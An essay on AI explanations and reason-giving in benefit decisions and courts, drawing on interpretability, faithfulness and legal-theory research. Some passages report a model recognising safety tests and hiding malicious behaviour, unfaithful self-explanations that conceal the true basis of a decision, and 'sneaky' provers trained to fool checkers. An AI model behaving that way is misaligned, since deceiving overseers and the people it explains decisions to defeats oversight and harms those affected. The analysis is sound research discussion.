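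Real systems are not rules picked at random, though. If the network agreed with the published points score on 1,000 of the 1,024 files, a letter describing the score would be wrong about only 24 of them. Rao's theorem requires only one error, which may be in a file very different from the claimant's. The agency could check whether the letter is right about files like hers, because only 55 differ from hers in one or two answers and it could run them all through the network. It couldn't do that with hundreds of pages of medical notes, because there are too many ways to change them.

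*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation that holds only near one file, such as one from LIME, can fit well on average and still be "wrong precisely where the user reads it". If a letter tells the claimant that she lost because of an old medical report and her ability to sit, she will assume that anyone with those two features would lose too. A good average fit doesn't guarantee that, because the average covers many files that don't share those features. In the paper's tests, however, a close fit usually meant that the explanation also held for the files that did.

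Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit that takes account of how well the model performs. Leaving out some small terms, it is

−log *Q*(*y*|*x*) + *L*|*e*| ≥ *C*(*y*|*x*)

Here *Q*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives to the right output *y* for the input *x*, so the first term is small when the model is good. |*e*| is the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to that input, and *L* is the number of bits needed to store one character. *C*(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the right output. If the task is complex and the model is good, the explanation has to be long.

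This limit matters for a model that writes essays or draws pictures, but it hardly matters for the claimant. A program that prints the output is never much longer than the output itself, so *C* can't be much larger than the output either. When the output is only "refuse" or "award", the inequality requires almost nothing. Suzuki and Wang conclude that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete, and that researchers should explain the parts that matter for a given use. Premise 2 of the numbered argument is compatible with this, since it requires the reasons a decision rests on, not a complete description of the system.

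Sarkar's argument also depends on measuring complexity by the number of settings in a model, but a model with many settings can behave simply. A language model that always adds correctly does the same thing as a pocket calculator, and "it adds the numbers" describes both. If a larger network applied the points score without the slips of a smaller one, the score would be a better explanation of the larger network. But *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares eleven image networks using five methods of explaining their outputs, and larger networks did not consistently get better explanations.

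### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can try to avoid the compression problem by looking inside the model for the few things that mattered. In a language model, only the last layer's numbers directly determine the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that connects the earlier layers to words as well. To build it, the researchers ran a thousand sample texts through a model, calculated how slightly changing one layer's numbers would affect the words the model might produce then or later, and averaged the results. With these averages, the lens can list the words that the numbers at any point in a new text tend to lead to, even if the model never produces them.

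In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers told the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. It only counted to five. The researchers' lens, a tool for reading the model's internal representations, also listed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the instruction nor the answer. In safety tests the lens sometimes listed "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model was registering that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed those representations, malicious behaviour that had been hidden could appear. The paper compares the difference between what a model can and can't report to the difference between planning a shopping trip, which people can describe, and adjusting their posture, which they mostly can't.

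If the agency used a language model to read the claimant's file, the lens might list "exaggerating" as the model processed her account of her pain. That would be a useful lead, especially if the model's letter to her didn't mention exaggeration. But the word alone wouldn't show whether the model had treated her as exaggerating or had considered the idea and rejected it. To find out, engineers could remove the representation of exaggeration and run the model on her file again. If the refusal became an award, they would know that the representation had affected the decision.

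They could conclude much less if the lens listed nothing suspicious. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, often a word or part of one, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It misses most of what the model represents. The lens also needs a model that produces words, so it would not work on a network whose only output is a fraud score. In 2026, researchers can sometimes show that a particular idea contributed to a decision, but they can't list everything that did.

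Another approach is to build readable parts into the model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) added a layer of human-readable concepts to two kinds of language model and trained versions of them, the largest using about a thousand times as much computing power as the smallest. The extra layer only slightly changed the rate at which performance improved with computing power, and all four measures of interpretability got better. This is good evidence against Sarkar's prediction, though the measures were the researchers' own. The final model had 8 billion settings, which is modest by 2026 standards. A layer of familiar concepts also can't express ideas that people have no words for, and some of AlphaZero's ideas may be of this kind.

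### Asking the model for its reasons

Asking a language model why it gave an answer is much easier, but it helps only if the reply can be trusted. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested such replies on the principle that a true explanation should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, a model read a description of a patient, said whether it thought the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then guessed the first model's answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it.

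If the guesses are right a share *A*₀ of the time without the explanation and *A*₁ with it, the score is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

which is the share of wrong guesses that the explanation put right, after subtracting any new mistakes it caused. An explanation that raised accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent would score a third. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those that other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an observer lacks.

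Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessing models got the next case wrong. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and cited the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve. Anyone who had read only the first explanation would have thought the victims' sex made no difference.

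This is the kind of concealment that laws against discrimination exist to prevent, but it does not seem to be typical. Mayne and colleagues found that the features most often associated with misleading explanations were usually central to the task. In income predictions, education and occupation raised the risk of a misleading explanation, while sex, race and age made almost no difference. Models seem to describe poorly how they weigh the features that matter most, which is less sinister but just as unhelpful to someone who wants to know why she lost.

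Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested whether ten models could show what would have changed their answers. Each model labelled a text, for instance as a favourable or unfavourable film review, made a small edit meant to reverse that label, and then labelled the edited text. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size.

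Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the main reasons for the label before making the edit. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the label less often. An agency that judged letters by how sensible they sounded would therefore have preferred explanations that were less true to the models' behaviour.

Among larger systems, size does not reliably predict how honest a model's explanations are. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in one family of small open models, but saw no clear trend among the leading commercial ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports rates of faithful reasoning, the highest being 90 per cent, for 12 models that work through a problem in writing before answering. Two models of the same size, 32 billion parameters, scored 56 and 81 per cent, so the way a developer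 trains a model probably matters more than how big it is.

The agency can check some of a model's statements by changing the file and running the model again, and the results may also satisfy EU law. This works well for a statement about the date of a medical report, but less well for a statement that the model discounted a letter because the doctor had not examined the claimant, since officials would have to invent the findings of an examination.

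### Training a model to show its working

Developers could also train models to produce reasoning that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a study at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model without this aim, rewarding it only for getting school mathematics problems right. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

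To prevent this, the researchers set up a game in which they trained a much smaller model, typically a thousandth of the size, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model earned rewards for solutions that the small model rated as convincing, but these had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. Over several rounds, the small model learned from earlier sneaky solutions and became harder to fool. By the end, people could judge the large model's helpful solutions about as well as those it had written before the training, and far more of its answers were right.

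The result was still less accurate than training for correct answers alone, at 60 per cent against 80 per cent, according to Kim and Lee's *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026). Those 20 extra mistakes in every 100 answers are ten times the gap between the points score and the network in the benefit example. Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by having one model solve the problem and a second model rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check, while keeping the same answer. In their tests, the solver got 57.0 per cent of the problems right and the rewritten solutions 56.9 per cent. The older method got 22.3 per cent in the same setting.

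Kim and Lee used small models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. Even if the translations were easier to check, they would not necessarily describe how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction, since they want people to be able to tell whether a solution is right, however the model arrived at it. That is enough for a mathematics problem. But if the solver refused a claimant because of her hospital, the translator might give her a tidy argument about desk work instead. That argument would help her only if it was sound or she could show that it wasn't.

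The training also needs problems with known answers. An agency could use old claims that auditors had examined thoroughly, but the model would learn the auditors' mistakes, as the network that copied its auditors' answers did. It would also learn to defend those mistakes in clear and convincing letters.

### Checking an answer without following it

Mathematicians have a way to rely on reasoning that nobody understands. Lean is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, step by step. In October 2026 OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. A mathematician who can't follow such a proof can still read the theorem, which may be one line long, and use Lean to confirm that the proof is valid. She has to check that the formal statement means what she thinks it means, but that is much less work than following the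 proof.

Benefit decisions have no such checker. Lean can check a proof because the theorem is stated exactly and fixed rules determine whether each step follows from the ones before. A criterion such as "unable to walk fifty metres safely" is not exact, and the evidence for it comes from doctors and the claimant's account. Bail decisions are even harder to check, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

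Software can check some parts of a decision, such as whether a regulation exists, whether a letter in the file contains the sentence quoted from it, and whether the points add up to 11. A check like this would have caught the invented case in the South African judgment. But software can't confirm that the doctor's sentence shows that the claimant can walk fifty metres, which is probably the step she wants to dispute.

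Even a perfect checker would give the claimant only part of what she needs. A mathematician who learns that a theorem is true can use it without knowing why. But if the agency could prove that the claimant's refusal was correct without being able to tell her why, she would know not to appeal, but not whether a new illness or a change in her working hours would make her eligible next year.

### Explanations that persuade too well

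Good writing can also help an institution defend a bad decision. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They compared AI systems with laypeople, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems kept this advantage after the experts had practised against the system that beat them.

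The main reason seems to be that AI systems supply more information more quickly. When the researchers limited an AI system to human typing speeds and message lengths, the coached experts matched it. These conversations were not about an agency's decisions, so the results may not carry over exactly. But a claimant who asks an agency's system why she was refused is in a weaker position than most of the participants. She has less information than the system, she may be ill, and the agency saves money if she gives up.

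Sarkar anticipated a version of this problem, arguing that people always give explanations for a purpose, so no explanation is neutral, and that a model could learn to adapt its explanations to manipulate people. Kirchner's experiment suggests how this could happen without anyone intending it. As the sneaky solutions got better at fooling the small model, people also found the mistakes in them harder to spot, though the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws. An agency that rewarded its system for letters that produced few appeals would be training it in much the same way.

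The agency should therefore judge its letters by whether they help people tell wrong refusals from right ones. Suppose it tests two letters on refusals that auditors have already examined, and the auditors found 100 wrong and 100 right. Without an explanation, 40 people in each group appeal.

| | Wrong refusals appealed | Right refusals appealed | All appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 40 | 40 | 80 |
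| Letter A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Letter B | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Letter A halves the number of appeals only by making people give up, though they might well rate it as clearer and more reassuring. Letter B leaves the number of appeals unchanged but directs them to the cases where they are needed. Limiting the length of letters and of any conversation would also help, given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about the source of the advantage. The claimant could also use her own AI assistant to look for weaknesses in the letter, much as people may use such tools to scrutinise officials more generally.

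### Reasons in plain words

Despite these difficulties, an agency can still tell the claimant which rule it applied, which facts it relied on and what would have changed the result. Its letter might read: "This benefit is for people who cannot do desk work for sixteen hours a week. We relied on your consultant's letter of 3 March, which states that you can do twenty. If a doctor reports that you can do fewer than sixteen, you will meet this condition." She can understand this explanation, check the consultant's letter and get another medical opinion. The agency's letter would not need to be longer if the system that found the consultant's letter were a thousand times larger, or had searched 400 pages to find it, more than a clerk would have read.

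Sarkar points out that people explain themselves in this way all the time. An employee who arrives late because her bus was cancelled can simply say so. Sarkar adds, drawing on Tim Miller's review of research in philosophy, social science and cognitive science, that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and that they choose a few causes from very many. The claimant wants to know why the agency refused the benefit rather than awarding it, and the sixteen-hour rule and the consultant's letter explain that.

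But the letter explains the decision accurately only if the rule and the facts in it actually settled the matter, so the agency has to organise its work to ensure that they do. It could let the network search the file and suggest findings, and then have an official or a simple program apply the rule to those findings. If the findings did not justify a refusal, the claimant would get the benefit, whatever the network's overall figure was. The agency could test a sample of letters by giving them to people who had not seen the files. If they could not work out the result from the rule and the facts, the letter must have left something out.

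Like the points score, this arrangement gives up some accuracy. It would still keep some of the advantage of a powerful system, which could find evidence that clerks miss, detect when two doctors contradict each other, and suggest which examination would settle the question.

Powerful language models also make it easier to help each claimant understand. Once officials have settled the rule, the facts and the change that would alter the decision, a model can translate them into Polish, use shorter sentences for someone who reads with difficulty, or illustrate "desk work" with tasks from the claimant's last job. The claimant can ask questions at any hour and repeat them as often as she likes. Few agencies could afford to provide this with human staff. Another program could check that every version of the letter still gives the same rule, facts and change.

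How much claimants would gain from this is still uncertain. The experiments by Mayne and by Kalyvas used models and human annotations to evaluate explanations, and did not test whether ordinary readers understood them. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may not capture how useful an explanation is to people. An agency could check whether claimants understand their letters by asking those who have read them what they would need to send in to change the result.

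Because such letters are possible, premise 2 of the numbered argument, which requires real reasons that the claimant or her adviser can understand, can stand. Karlan and Kugelberg's charge of impossibility would be serious if progress in AI made true and understandable reasons unattainable, but an agency can keep giving such reasons, however capable its systems become, as long as it bases its decisions on things it can state. This also weakens premise 3, because an institution that uses an inscrutable system to find evidence can still give the reasons for its decision. Premise 3 remains true of an institution that lets the system's overall figure determine the decision.

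Some decisions can't easily be rearranged in this way, because the fact they rely on is a prediction. A judge might tell a defendant that the law allows detention when there is a high risk of flight, that a program put his risk at 70 per cent, and that a figure below 50 would have led to his release. This explanation gives the rule, the fact and what would have changed the outcome in plain words. But the defendant can't dispute the 70 per cent figure unless somebody can tell him what it is based on.

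## Law as public text compared with rules set by code or data

The letter about desk work lets the claimant dispute the meaning of the rule as well as her consultant's opinion. Suppose she can type for twenty hours a week, but only lying down. She could accept every fact in the letter and still argue that typing in bed is not what Parliament meant by desk work. She can argue this because the rule is written in words, and people can disagree about what words mean until a court decides.

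In *Code-Driven Law*, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt (2020) argues that the rule of law depends on disputes over how to interpret legal texts. She contrasts text-driven rules, which bind people through words that somebody has to interpret, with code-driven rules, which bind people through software that carries them out. Data-driven rules rely on predictions learned from past data.

### The same rule in words, software and predictions

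An official who applies the rule stated in words must decide whether typing in bed counts as desk work. The words alone do not settle this, so he has to choose a reading. Hildebrandt argues that anyone who makes such a choice must give reasons for it. The claimant can contest the official's reading, and an independent court has the last word. On this view, the duty to give reasons comes from the nature of written law as well as from the interests of claimants.

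Hildebrandt regards the vagueness of legal language as an advantage. Words such as "reasonable" let a court apply an old law to a situation its drafters did not foresee. If Parliament passed the sixteen-hour rule when desk work meant sitting in an office, a court could ask what the rule was for, and later claimants could rely on the court's answer.

A programmer cannot leave the question open, because software needs exact conditions. The programmer might have the program refuse anyone whose form shows sixteen or more hours of keyboard work a week, which interprets the statute for every claimant without hearing from any of them. If the program also stops payments by itself, making, interpreting and applying the rule all happen in one step. Hildebrandt describes this as freezing the future. Programmers can add exceptions, but only for situations they have thought of, and the form may have no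 box for working while lying down. The Australian debt algorithm had this fault, since somebody had decided in advance to treat a year's income as if people earned it evenly.

Courts can still overrule such a program. Hildebrandt expects that if they do, many people will sue because the software has misdescribed their situation, and the lawsuits will reduce the savings that justified the software. She fears legislatures will respond by limiting appeals. The agency could then apply an arbitrary rule consistently, with no court to test it against the rest of the law.

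In a data-driven version of the rule, the agency would train a model on old files to estimate how likely officials would have been to refuse a file like the claimant's, without defining desk work. Duarte, in *Anticipating legal protection under data- and code-driven normativity*, objects that this reduces facts to data points. Whether the claimant can work lying down becomes one number among many, and nobody asks what it means for the purpose of the benefit. Hildebrandt adds that nobody can train a model on future data, so its designers have to assume that new cases will resemble old ones. She says code "scales the past", which describes a predictive model even better.

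A prediction can also come true because people believe it. Suppose the agency refuses 100 claimants who can work only lying down, 20 of them appeal, and 10 win. If the agency starts telling claimants that its model predicts they will lose, and the 20 who would have appealed do not, the next version of the model will be trained on 100 refusals that no tribunal overturned, and the prediction will look accurate.

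Hildebrandt, in *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency*, traces the structure of modern law to the printing press. Researchers at COHUBICOL, her European-funded project on law and computing, conclude that nobody should assume the rule of law will survive a change of medium. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that the rule of law needs print. Courts heard arguments about the meaning of laws long before printing, and software designed to allow appeals might preserve that practice.

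### Rules that nobody can disobey

Laurence Diver, who worked on the same project, is more worried about losing the gap between a rule and its enforcement. Even under a tyrant, somebody has to read a written rule and act on it, so there is time to interpret it, contest it or disobey. In COHUBICOL's *Computational legalism*, Diver argues that software closes this gap because the program's text is also what enforces the rule. Lawyers use "legalism" for the attitude that people should follow rules just because the proper authority issued them. Diver thinks software imposes an extreme form of this, since people cannot even choose whether to comply.

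He lists further features that make the problem worse. Users cannot see how the code works or why it was written that way. It acts immediately, it is hard to change once installed, and one program can govern very many people. Private companies often write it without public debate.

Diver's argument is clearest for prohibitions. A driver can break a speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital, but not if software limits the car's speed. A benefits claimant cannot disobey a refusal, whoever issues it, but a clerk can depart from the rule for her. If she misses the deadline for a monthly report because she is in hospital, the clerk might hold her file for a week, whereas a program would stop her payments at midnight. The agency could, however, program a two-week delay and a warning, so some of what Diver criticises comes from bad design.

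Diver seems to agree, since *Digisprudence* (2022) proposes design features that could make code legitimate. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where academics recommend one another's work, endorses his view that code must be legitimate from the start because later repairs often fail. Hildebrandt also wants to build legal protection into such systems. She argues that people should at least be able to appeal to an independent court, learn the logic of an automated decision and get a legal justification from whoever uses the system. She points out that explaining the software does not justify the decision, so an agency that published its entire program would still owe the claimant an argument that typing in bed is desk work.

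### The case for code and personalised rules

Written law often protects people less well than Hildebrandt's account suggests. A ruling on what "desk work" means might take two years. Claimants with good advisers will argue about the phrase while others give up, and two clerks in the same office may read it differently. A program applies the same reading to everyone on the same day. If the agency publishes the program, one successful challenge can correct it for everyone.

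In an invented example, 5 per cent of the agency's 10,000 claimants have circumstances that the drafters did not foresee. Clerks misapply the rule to 8 per cent of ordinary claimants and get half of the unusual ones wrong, which makes 1,010 mistakes. A program gets every ordinary claim right and every unusual one wrong, which makes 500. If *u* is the share of unusual claims, the program makes fewer mistakes as long as

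*u* < 0.08(1 − *u*) + 0.5*u*

which holds whenever *u* is below about 14 per cent. But all the program's mistakes fall on people in unusual situations, and it will repeat them every year until somebody changes it.

Hildebrandt would reply that consistency is only one of law's aims. She follows the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who held that law should also be just and serve public purposes. These aims can conflict, and a system that always puts certainty first fails the other two. That is a good reason to let people decide the unusual claims, but it does not show that they should decide the 9,500 ordinary ones.

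Some legal scholars think that technology could make rules fit people better. Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predict that lawmakers will state a general aim and machines will turn it into a specific instruction for each person in each situation. Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat argue for personalised law, which would set rules according to each person's characteristics, so a skilled driver might have a higher speed limit than a poor one. The sixteen-hour rule is crude, because some people who can work sixteen hours could never earn a living and others who can work only fourteen could. A personalised rule might set the limit at eleven hours for our claimant and twenty-two for her neighbour.

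The claimant could know her own limit better than she now knows what counts as desk work. But if the limit came from a model that people cannot understand, she could not tell whether eleven hours was fair or why her neighbour had twice as many. The two of them would also find it hard to campaign against their limits, because they would have no common rule to discuss. Income tax also takes account of personal differences, but people can argue about its rates because Parliament publishes them. Personalised rules are therefore compatible with a right to reasons if a person can work out the result from a public formula.

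Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, goes further toward predictability. He imagines a new democracy in 2030 in which human legislators write the laws and a state language model, "Judge.AI", applies them. It can also give people advisory opinions before they act. The claimant could ask whether she would lose the benefit if she took a ten-hour job. Kieffaber thinks textualists, who want judges to go by the meaning of a law's words, have to welcome such a system. It would help people plan, which is a large part of what Vredenburgh wants from reasons. But it would not help the claimant change the state's interpretation of "desk work" unless another body could hear her argument.

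### Judging AI judges by their opinions

A language model does not fit neatly into Hildebrandt's categories. It learns from data and runs as code, but it reads laws and writes opinions in ordinary words. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, proposed accepting such a system as a judge if its opinions were good enough, however it produced them. In his test, the program and, say, ten average human judges would decide the same cases, and a panel of experienced judges would assess the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average human judge.

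The panel would choose the opinions that persuaded it. Volokh prefers this to asking which were correct, because experts disagree about correctness and one expert may find several answers defensible. A panel that is persuaded by an opinion has accepted its result as right. For findings of fact, he would have organisers who know the truth about each case count how often each contestant found it.

His AI judge would decide by writing an opinion for every possible result and picking the most persuasive. If *M*(*r*) is the best opinion it can write for the result *r*, and *P* is its estimate of how persuasive an opinion is, it chooses the *r* that makes

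*P*(*M*(*r*))

as large as possible. Suppose it scores its opinion refusing the claimant at 71 out of 100 and its opinion awarding her the benefit at 70. It refuses her, and she gets a confident opinion without learning that an almost equally good one went the other way.

The method also depends on the program's ability to judge its own drafts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examiners found "cardinal errors" and said of the models' work that "it looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When the researchers had another model mark the answers, its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. Newer models may do better on the exam, but the results show why a court should not rely on a program alone to judge how persuasive its own drafts are.

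Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to advocates. Their experience is less reassuring now that AI systems have out-persuaded champion debaters in Hackenburg's experiments. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) predicts an arms race in which judges use AI to make their opinions more convincing and the public becomes more cynical to avoid being fooled. If he is right, a persuasive opinion will be weaker evidence of a sound decision, and Volokh's test will become less useful as AI systems improve.

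*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2025) shows another weakness in the persuasion test. The Chicago law professor Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 American federal judges. The materials came from a real war-crimes case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model, while the judges were more easily swayed by considerations the law treats as irrelevant.

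A Washington Post article, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, remarked that this shows either that human judges are fallible or that they are wiser. One case and 31 judges are too few to show which, and GPT-4o is an old model. But if a panel of retired judges shared their colleagues' sympathies, they might find an opinion that followed precedent less persuasive, and the AI judge could fail Volokh's test because it applied the law. Coan and Surden (2025) raise the opposite worry, that a model's analysis can seem neutral when it is not, and compare its appeal to the old dream of taking the judge's personality out of law. Posner thinks AI is unlikely to replace human judges soon, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of his April 2026 lecture.

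### Whether an opinion can be the reason for a decision that something else produced

Volokh accepts that the AI judge's opinion would not have to be a true account of how it reached the result. He thinks the same is true of human judges, who react to a witness or a litigant and then write explanations that they hope will persuade. He cites research suggesting that judges' emotional reactions to litigants often influence their decisions, even where the law does not allow it. Still, he would condemn a judge who decided a case to please voters and then wrote respectable reasons for it. An AI judge with no career to advance could not be insincere in that way, though he concedes that it could not be sincere either.

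Legal scholars disagree about whether reasons need to come from someone's motives. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023) argue that administrative law is concerned with motivating reasons, which are considerations that favour a decision and that the decision-maker "actually considered". An official can say what moved him, and others can scrutinise his answer. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, reply that only the quality of the justification matters. A clerk's private motives are as hidden as a neural network's workings and may have nothing to do with whether his decision is lawful. When he explains a refusal, he speaks for the agency, so he has to reconstruct its reasons, not his own.

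Slosser and Olsen are right that a clerk's dislike of a claimant need not matter if he refuses her claim for a lawful reason. But an institution can give a reason other than the one it acted on. If an agency's network marked the claimant down because of her hospital, the agency relied on the hospital, whatever its letter says about desk work. Courts in many countries can set aside a decision because an agency took something irrelevant into account, and they could not do this if only the quality of the stated reasons mattered.

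Judges often reach a view by the end of a hearing and work out their reasons later, but the reasons can still control the result. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they could not find good reasons for their first view and had to change it. The written opinion therefore explains the decision in the sense that the judge would have decided differently if the argument had failed. A refusal letter from a clerk who must refuse everyone below a cut-off does not explain the decision in this sense, because the refusal stands however weak the letter's reasons are.

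Volokh's AI judge does better by this standard than he claims. It chooses its result by comparing opinions, so the quality of the written argument affects who wins, though the program might be responding to elegant phrasing instead of good law. A system that produced a figure first and then wrote an opinion to match would do much worse.

Posner and Saran offer a small example of people adopting reasons they did not write. Their summary of the experiment, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), opens with a note that the language model Claude wrote it from their paper and that they lightly edited it. Few readers would object, because both men know their research and can correct or defend every sentence. A judge who signs an AI's draft can make its reasons his own in the same way, if he would have refused to sign a badly argued draft.

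Under American administrative law, a court normally upholds an agency's decision only on the grounds that the agency gave for it. If the claimant proves that typing in bed is not desk work, the agency cannot defend its refusal in court with a new reason. An agency that uses a language model could follow the same rule and decide the claim afresh whenever a stated ground failed, which would at least make the reasons in its letters matter.

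### Law that people can no longer know

All of this assumes that people can read the opinions and keep up with the rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers what would happen if AI systems wrote, interpreted and enforced law much faster and more cleverly than people can. Kolt draws on Lon Fuller and other legal philosophers, who held that laws should be public, general, clear, reasonably stable and possible to obey.

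Kolt worries that AI systems might make law unstable by changing rules so quickly that nobody could know what the law was at a given moment. The definition of desk work might change three times between the claimant's application and her hearing. AI judges might also base opinions on reasoning that people cannot follow, and they might set standards that people cannot meet, such as a duty to take precautions against more risks than anyone could comprehend. A small landlord could then break the law every day without being careless. Rules that adapted in real time would also lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and Kolt thinks they would amount to arbitrary power rather than law. But he notes that AI might make laws more consistent, which could strengthen the rule of law.

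His evidence so far is modest. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it plans to use AI to draft national laws. In both cases a government can still decide when a law takes effect. The law was also hard to know long before AI, since few people have read their country's tax code. An AI assistant could tell the claimant today's rule in a few seconds, but not what the rule will be when she has finished retraining for a new job, so rapid change would harm her even if she knew the current rules perfectly. A legislature could prevent much of this harm by requiring months of notice before a rule changes.

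Kolt also worries that AI could detect and punish every breach of the law, however small, which would end the disobedience that Diver values. Someone who wanted to challenge an unjust rule might be punished before any court had heard her. Only a few companies make the leading models, so the same model might draft a statute, apply it for the agency and decide the appeal. Hildebrandt's independent court would still be formally independent, but it would probably share the agency's reading of "desk work" when a claimant disputed it.

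Incomprehensible opinions do the most damage in courts that set precedents. A jury does not have to give reasons, partly because its verdict does not bind anyone else, but later claimants, employers and officials rely on an appeal court's opinion to learn what the law is. If the court decided by an incomprehensible argument that typing in bed is desk work, other people might still apply that result, but they could not work out what it implied for someone who can work only standing up. The two sides could not solve this by waiving their right to reasons, because everyone else would still have to live under a rule that nobody could understand.

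## Reason-giving as a guard against people losing control of their institutions

A country could lose control of its courts without anyone abolishing them. Judges might still hear cases and sign opinions while AI systems found the facts, proposed the result and wrote the opinions, which the judges no longer tried to follow. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how something like this could happen to states, economies and cultures. They argue that people could lose their influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, each of which seems sensible to whoever takes it, and that this loss could be as permanent as one caused by a sudden disaster. Most warnings about AI concern sudden disasters, caused by the systems themselves or by someone who misuses them.

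Kulveit and colleagues start by explaining why institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and it needs most citizens to obey the law without being forced. A government that enrages these people loses revenue, or finds that its police refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a state without it.

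The closest comparison is with states that live on oil, which need less from their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues note that this can make such states less answerable to their people. Norway's history suggests that this is not inevitable, since the country was a settled democracy before it found large oil reserves in 1969 and has remained one. One country is weak evidence, but it gives some reason to think institutions built beforehand can survive when a state needs its people less. A duty to give reasons would also have to be established beforehand.

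### What would change in courts and agencies

People write, interpret and enforce the laws that set out what the state owes them and how they can act against it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take a growing part in this work, perhaps including judicial decisions. People would then have less say in how the law applies, and the law might become too complicated for them to deal with directly, which also worries Kolt. Elections would continue, but politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law was. Crime and petty corruption might fall, so the change could look like good government. Pettit would object to such a state even if it stayed benevolent, and Kulveit and colleagues say it would have less reason to do so.

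If each of the welfare agency's 10,000 claims takes five hours to decide and a caseworker works 1,600 hours a year, the agency needs about 31 caseworkers. A minister who wanted to refuse every claim from one district would need all 31 to go along. If a neural network decided the claims under three supervisors, the minister would need only those three.

*Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) finds no country in which AI has replaced human judges, though courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak use a system that recommends a sentencing range for some crimes. American agencies have moved faster than courts. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Over the same period, the government cut its staff and made many career officials easier to dismiss.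 AI may not have caused those cuts, but a government can cut staff more easily when it expects software to do their work.

### How a duty to give reasons could slow the process

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI outputs to be highly understandable, so that people can continue to navigate the law themselves. They do not use this to argue for a right to reasons, but such an argument follows fairly naturally.

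If an agency owes real reasons, it needs people who can tell good reasons from bad ones. Tribunal members, advisers and caseworkers have to keep their skills, and someone has to train their successors. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) illustrates this need with an example from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians checked the proof and rewrote it so that others could build on it. Park worries that the United States is training fewer people who could do this. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and Harvard more than halved its doctoral intake.

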